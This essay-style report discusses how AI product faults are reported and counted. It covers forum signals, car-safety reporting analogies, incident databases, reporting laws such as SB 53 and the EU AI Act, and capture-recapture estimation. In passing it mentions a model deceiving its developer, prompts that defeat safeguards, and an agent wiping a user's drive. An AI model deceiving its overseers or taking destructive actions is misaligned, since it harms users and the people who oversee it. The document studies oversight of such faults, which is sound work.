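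Social media may work better for detecting faults in AI products than for detecting side effects of medicines. Chatbot users are already online, and they can post the exact text of a failure for others to try, whereas patients can't share a side effect for strangers to reproduce. However, people are more likely to identify with an AI product than with a medicine, which may distort what they report. Someone could test this by listing AI faults with confirmed dates, including the six that Anthropic traced in 2025 and 2026, and checking whether a program that reads forums would have raised an alarm before the company did. The list should also include false alarms, because otherwise a program that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score.

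### Complaints and compulsory reports about cars

American drivers can send complaints about their cars to NHTSA, but a maker's own records may contain many times more incidents, as the case of phantom braking showed. Congress partly addressed this problem in 2000 by passing the TREAD Act, after faulty Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles caused many deaths. The Act requires larger car makers to send NHTSA regular figures on complaints, warranty claims and reported injuries. The government's data can therefore include complaints that customers made only to the dealer or manufacturer.

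Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The owner's loyalty matters less under this rule, because the company has to report the crash even if the owner would rather defend the car. But a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Some makers receive data from the car automatically, while others may hear of a crash only from a customer, a lawyer or the press. If two makers' cars each have 100 such crashes, and one maker learns of 90 while the other learns of 10, the maker with better monitoring will look nine times as dangerous. Partly for this reason, NHTSA warns against using the figures for simple comparisons.

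Compulsory reporting can also penalise companies for looking for incidents. An AI company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that keeps few records. If regulators judge companies by the number of incidents, companies have a reason to monitor less, so regulators should also ask how each company looks for incidents and inspect a random sample of its records.

### Public databases of AI incidents

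The AI Incident Database lists events in which an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Because an allegation is enough, editors can include an event before anyone has proved what caused it. Each entry can hold several articles about the same event, so an event reported by ten newspapers still counts as one incident.

The OECD's monitor covers more news because software processes the articles first, but the software sometimes labels them oddly. For example, the entry about marketers who flooded r/biohackers with posts lists the business function as "Citizen/customer service", although the firms were advertising. Software also wrote the entry's explanation of why this was an incident and not just a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly cause harm but hasn't yet. The labels are useful for finding articles, but researchers should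 read the articles before counting the labels.

Neither collection suits a flaw that has not hurt anyone. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a system modelled on computer security, where researchers routinely report weaknesses before criminals use them. People who find flaws would use a standard form and follow agreed rules. AI companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban people who look for them in good faith. A coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

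This would help a skilled tester more than an ordinary victim. A programmer who finds that an agent confuses a project folder with the root of a drive could report the flaw before anyone loses data, while a user whose drive has already been wiped may not know what the agent did.

### What companies must report

Several laws now require AI companies to tell governments about serious incidents:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient |
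|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |
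| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Usually 15 days at most, and 10 after a death | National authorities |

SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", such as injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The European definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to someone's health or property. Even under that definition, most erased drives probably wouldn't qualify, and a chatbot that had become worse at programming certainly wouldn't. None of these laws would have required Anthropic to report the declines in Claude's quality that its users noticed.

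SB 53 also requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a report can reach the authorities even if Reddit users downvote it and no journalist covers it. However, the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without identifying details. Outsiders may learn that incidents happened but not which product was involved, so they can't use the summary to check a company's denial.

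The reporting deadlines start only after the company discovers the incident or decides that it has happened. Companies often depend on users to tell them about incidents. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product. If users discount one another's complaints until nobody sends any, the company may never learn that it has an incident to report.

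### Better ways to collect reports

Many people who would never post on a forum might press a feedback button or write to an independent body. Private channels avoid hostile replies and downvotes, but they can hide the scale of a problem. In the Reddit discussions that Li and colleagues analysed, users of Gemini, Mistral and Claude complained that companies had not answered their messages. Companies could at least acknowledge each report and publish regular totals by product and type of fault. Car makers already send such totals to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The totals would still be a poor way to rank companies, because the company with the most convenient feedback button would receive the most reports.

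WEB-RADR also built a phone app for reporting side effects. According to IMI, the European research partnership behind the project, people downloaded the app over 10,000 times, but in Europe it brought in few reports compared with other routes. In Burkina Faso and Zambia, where local authorities promoted it, reporting increased markedly. Users wanted confirmation that somebody had received their report, and they wanted to trust the organisation behind the app. A neutral body might therefore hear from both people who distrust an AI company and fans who don't want to embarrass it in public.

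A structured form can make a report much easier to check. It should have fields for the product and version, the settings, the time of the failure, the exact prompt, what the user expected and what happened instead. For an agent, it should also collect the whole session, including pauses, because one Claude Code fault appeared only after an hour of inactivity. Most fields should be optional, because long forms drive people away, and novices and distressed users are the least able to complete them. Reports from WEB-RADR's shorter app form were slightly less complete than conventional ones, but their clinical quality was almost as good, and some contributed to confirmed warnings about medicines.

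Investigators shouldn't reject a report just because they can't reproduce the failure. A chatbot may give different answers to the same prompt. If a prompt triggers a fault 5% of the time, an investigator who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing it, and would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The company may also have changed the model since the user's report, and nobody should try to reproduce a suicide or a psychotic episode.

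An independent organisation could verify who the reporters are without publishing their names. NASA has done something similar for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and others give their names so that analysts can call them with questions, and staff remove the names before adding the reports to a database. The aviation regulator usually doesn't penalise someone who promptly reports an accidental violation. A similar system for AI products could confirm that a reporter is a real customer and that ten reports come from ten people, which would answer the most common accusations against reporters. Deleting the names afterward would also protect them from leaks and from demands like OpenAI's subpoenas. But a verified person can still be mistaken or paid. Most of the influencers who promoted Nvidia, for example, would have passed an identity check.

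Logs can settle questions that a user's memory and reputation cannot, such as which command an agent ran, which model answered and whether the user approved the action. The company usually controls the most complete records, but it has a stake in what they show and may delete them before anyone asks for them. An investigator should therefore ask the company to preserve the records as soon as a serious report arrives, and compare them with the user's own copy. The investigator should see only the records needed, since a log of a private conversation may reveal more than the user realised when agreeing to share it.

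A collector can also give more weight to people who report something that goes against their interests or loyalties. Suppose devoted users of an agent would post a particular complaint with probability 10% if the fault were real and 0.5% if it weren't, while fans of a rival would post it with probability 40% and 10%. The complaint would have a likelihood ratio of 20 if it came from a devoted user, but only 4 if it came from a rival's fan. Anyone can claim to have loved a product for years, so the loyalty should be visible in what the person wrote before the complaint. Companies' admissions need the same care, because a company may exaggerate the faults of an old model to sell a new one.

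Collectors can act on a report without believing it. They can record it as alleged, then decide whether to check it by comparing the cost of checking with the harm they might prevent. If a check costs $500 and could prevent $50,000 of damage, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the fault is real exceeds 1%. A fan of the product who thinks a complaint is probably false can therefore still agree with a critic that an engineer should look at it.

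A person with a language model could submit thousands of plausible but false reports and keep investigators too busy to find the real faults. Readers may also treat allegations as confirmed incidents, or a company may dismiss the entire database because some entries are only allegations. Each entry should show whether anyone has checked it and what they found. Collectors should keep the entries that proved false, so that others can learn how often such reports are wrong.

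None of these measures produces a fair ranking of products. To get one, researchers would do better to ask a random sample of each product's users about specific events, such as whether the agent had, in the past month, deleted a file they wanted to keep. A failure would then be counted without anyone having to post a report that stays visible and satisfies a collector. If researchers also avoid asking whose fault it was, the two communities in the first example would report the same 500 failures, apart from errors of memory and honesty. The researchers would also know how many people they had asked and how much each person used the product, so they could calculate a rate. Very rare disasters would need an enormous sample, so reports and company logs remain the only practical sources for those.

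### Estimating the failures that nobody recorded

Capture-recapture can estimate how many incidents are missing from both of two databases. Ecologists use the method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then later catch a second group and count how many have marks.

Suppose one source lists 60 incidents with an AI agent, another lists 40, and 12 appear in both. The first source has found 12 of the second source's 40 incidents, or 30%. If those 40 are a fair sample of all incidents, the first source has found about 30% of the total, so the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. In general,

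total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200.

Together the sources list 88 different incidents, which leaves about 112 of the estimated 200 that neither has recorded. Only 12 incidents appear in both sources, so chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to about 191, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 117 to 265.

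The calculation assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make an incident more or less likely to appear in the other. Incident databases often violate this assumption because they are compiled from the same newspapers. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, and 150 of them reached the press. The first source lists 50 of these and 10 others, while the second lists 36 of these and 4 others. If the sources are otherwise independent, about 12 incidents will appear in both, so the estimate will again be 200. That is close to the number of incidents that reached the press, but only a fifth of the true total.

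Capture-recapture estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between two sources, and loyalty can make that estimate too low. If fans suppress most complaints about an agent before they reach either source, both sources will mainly record the few failures that were too severe to ignore, and the large overlap will make it seem that few incidents are missing. An agent with less devoted users may have more of its minor failures recorded, and a smaller overlap, so its estimate will be higher even if it fails equally often. Capture-recapture therefore doesn't correct a ranking based on biased reports.

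Divided communities can also push the estimate up. If one source relies on an agent's fans and another on its critics, and the two groups describe different kinds of failure, the sources may have too few incidents in common. With 4 shared incidents instead of 12, the estimate would be 600. The estimate also rises when investigators fail to recognise that two anonymous reports describe the same event. If they miss 4 of the 12 matches, it rises to 300. Invented reports that appear in only one source also raise the estimate.

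When both sources depend on the same press coverage, and investigators have verified and matched the incidents carefully, the estimate is usually best read as a minimum. A third source can help show whether the first two overlap more than they should, but it can't reveal failures that none of the three could have found. Sources are most useful when they find incidents in unrelated ways. For example, a complaint that fans have voted down could still appear in a random survey of users or an audit of the company's logs.
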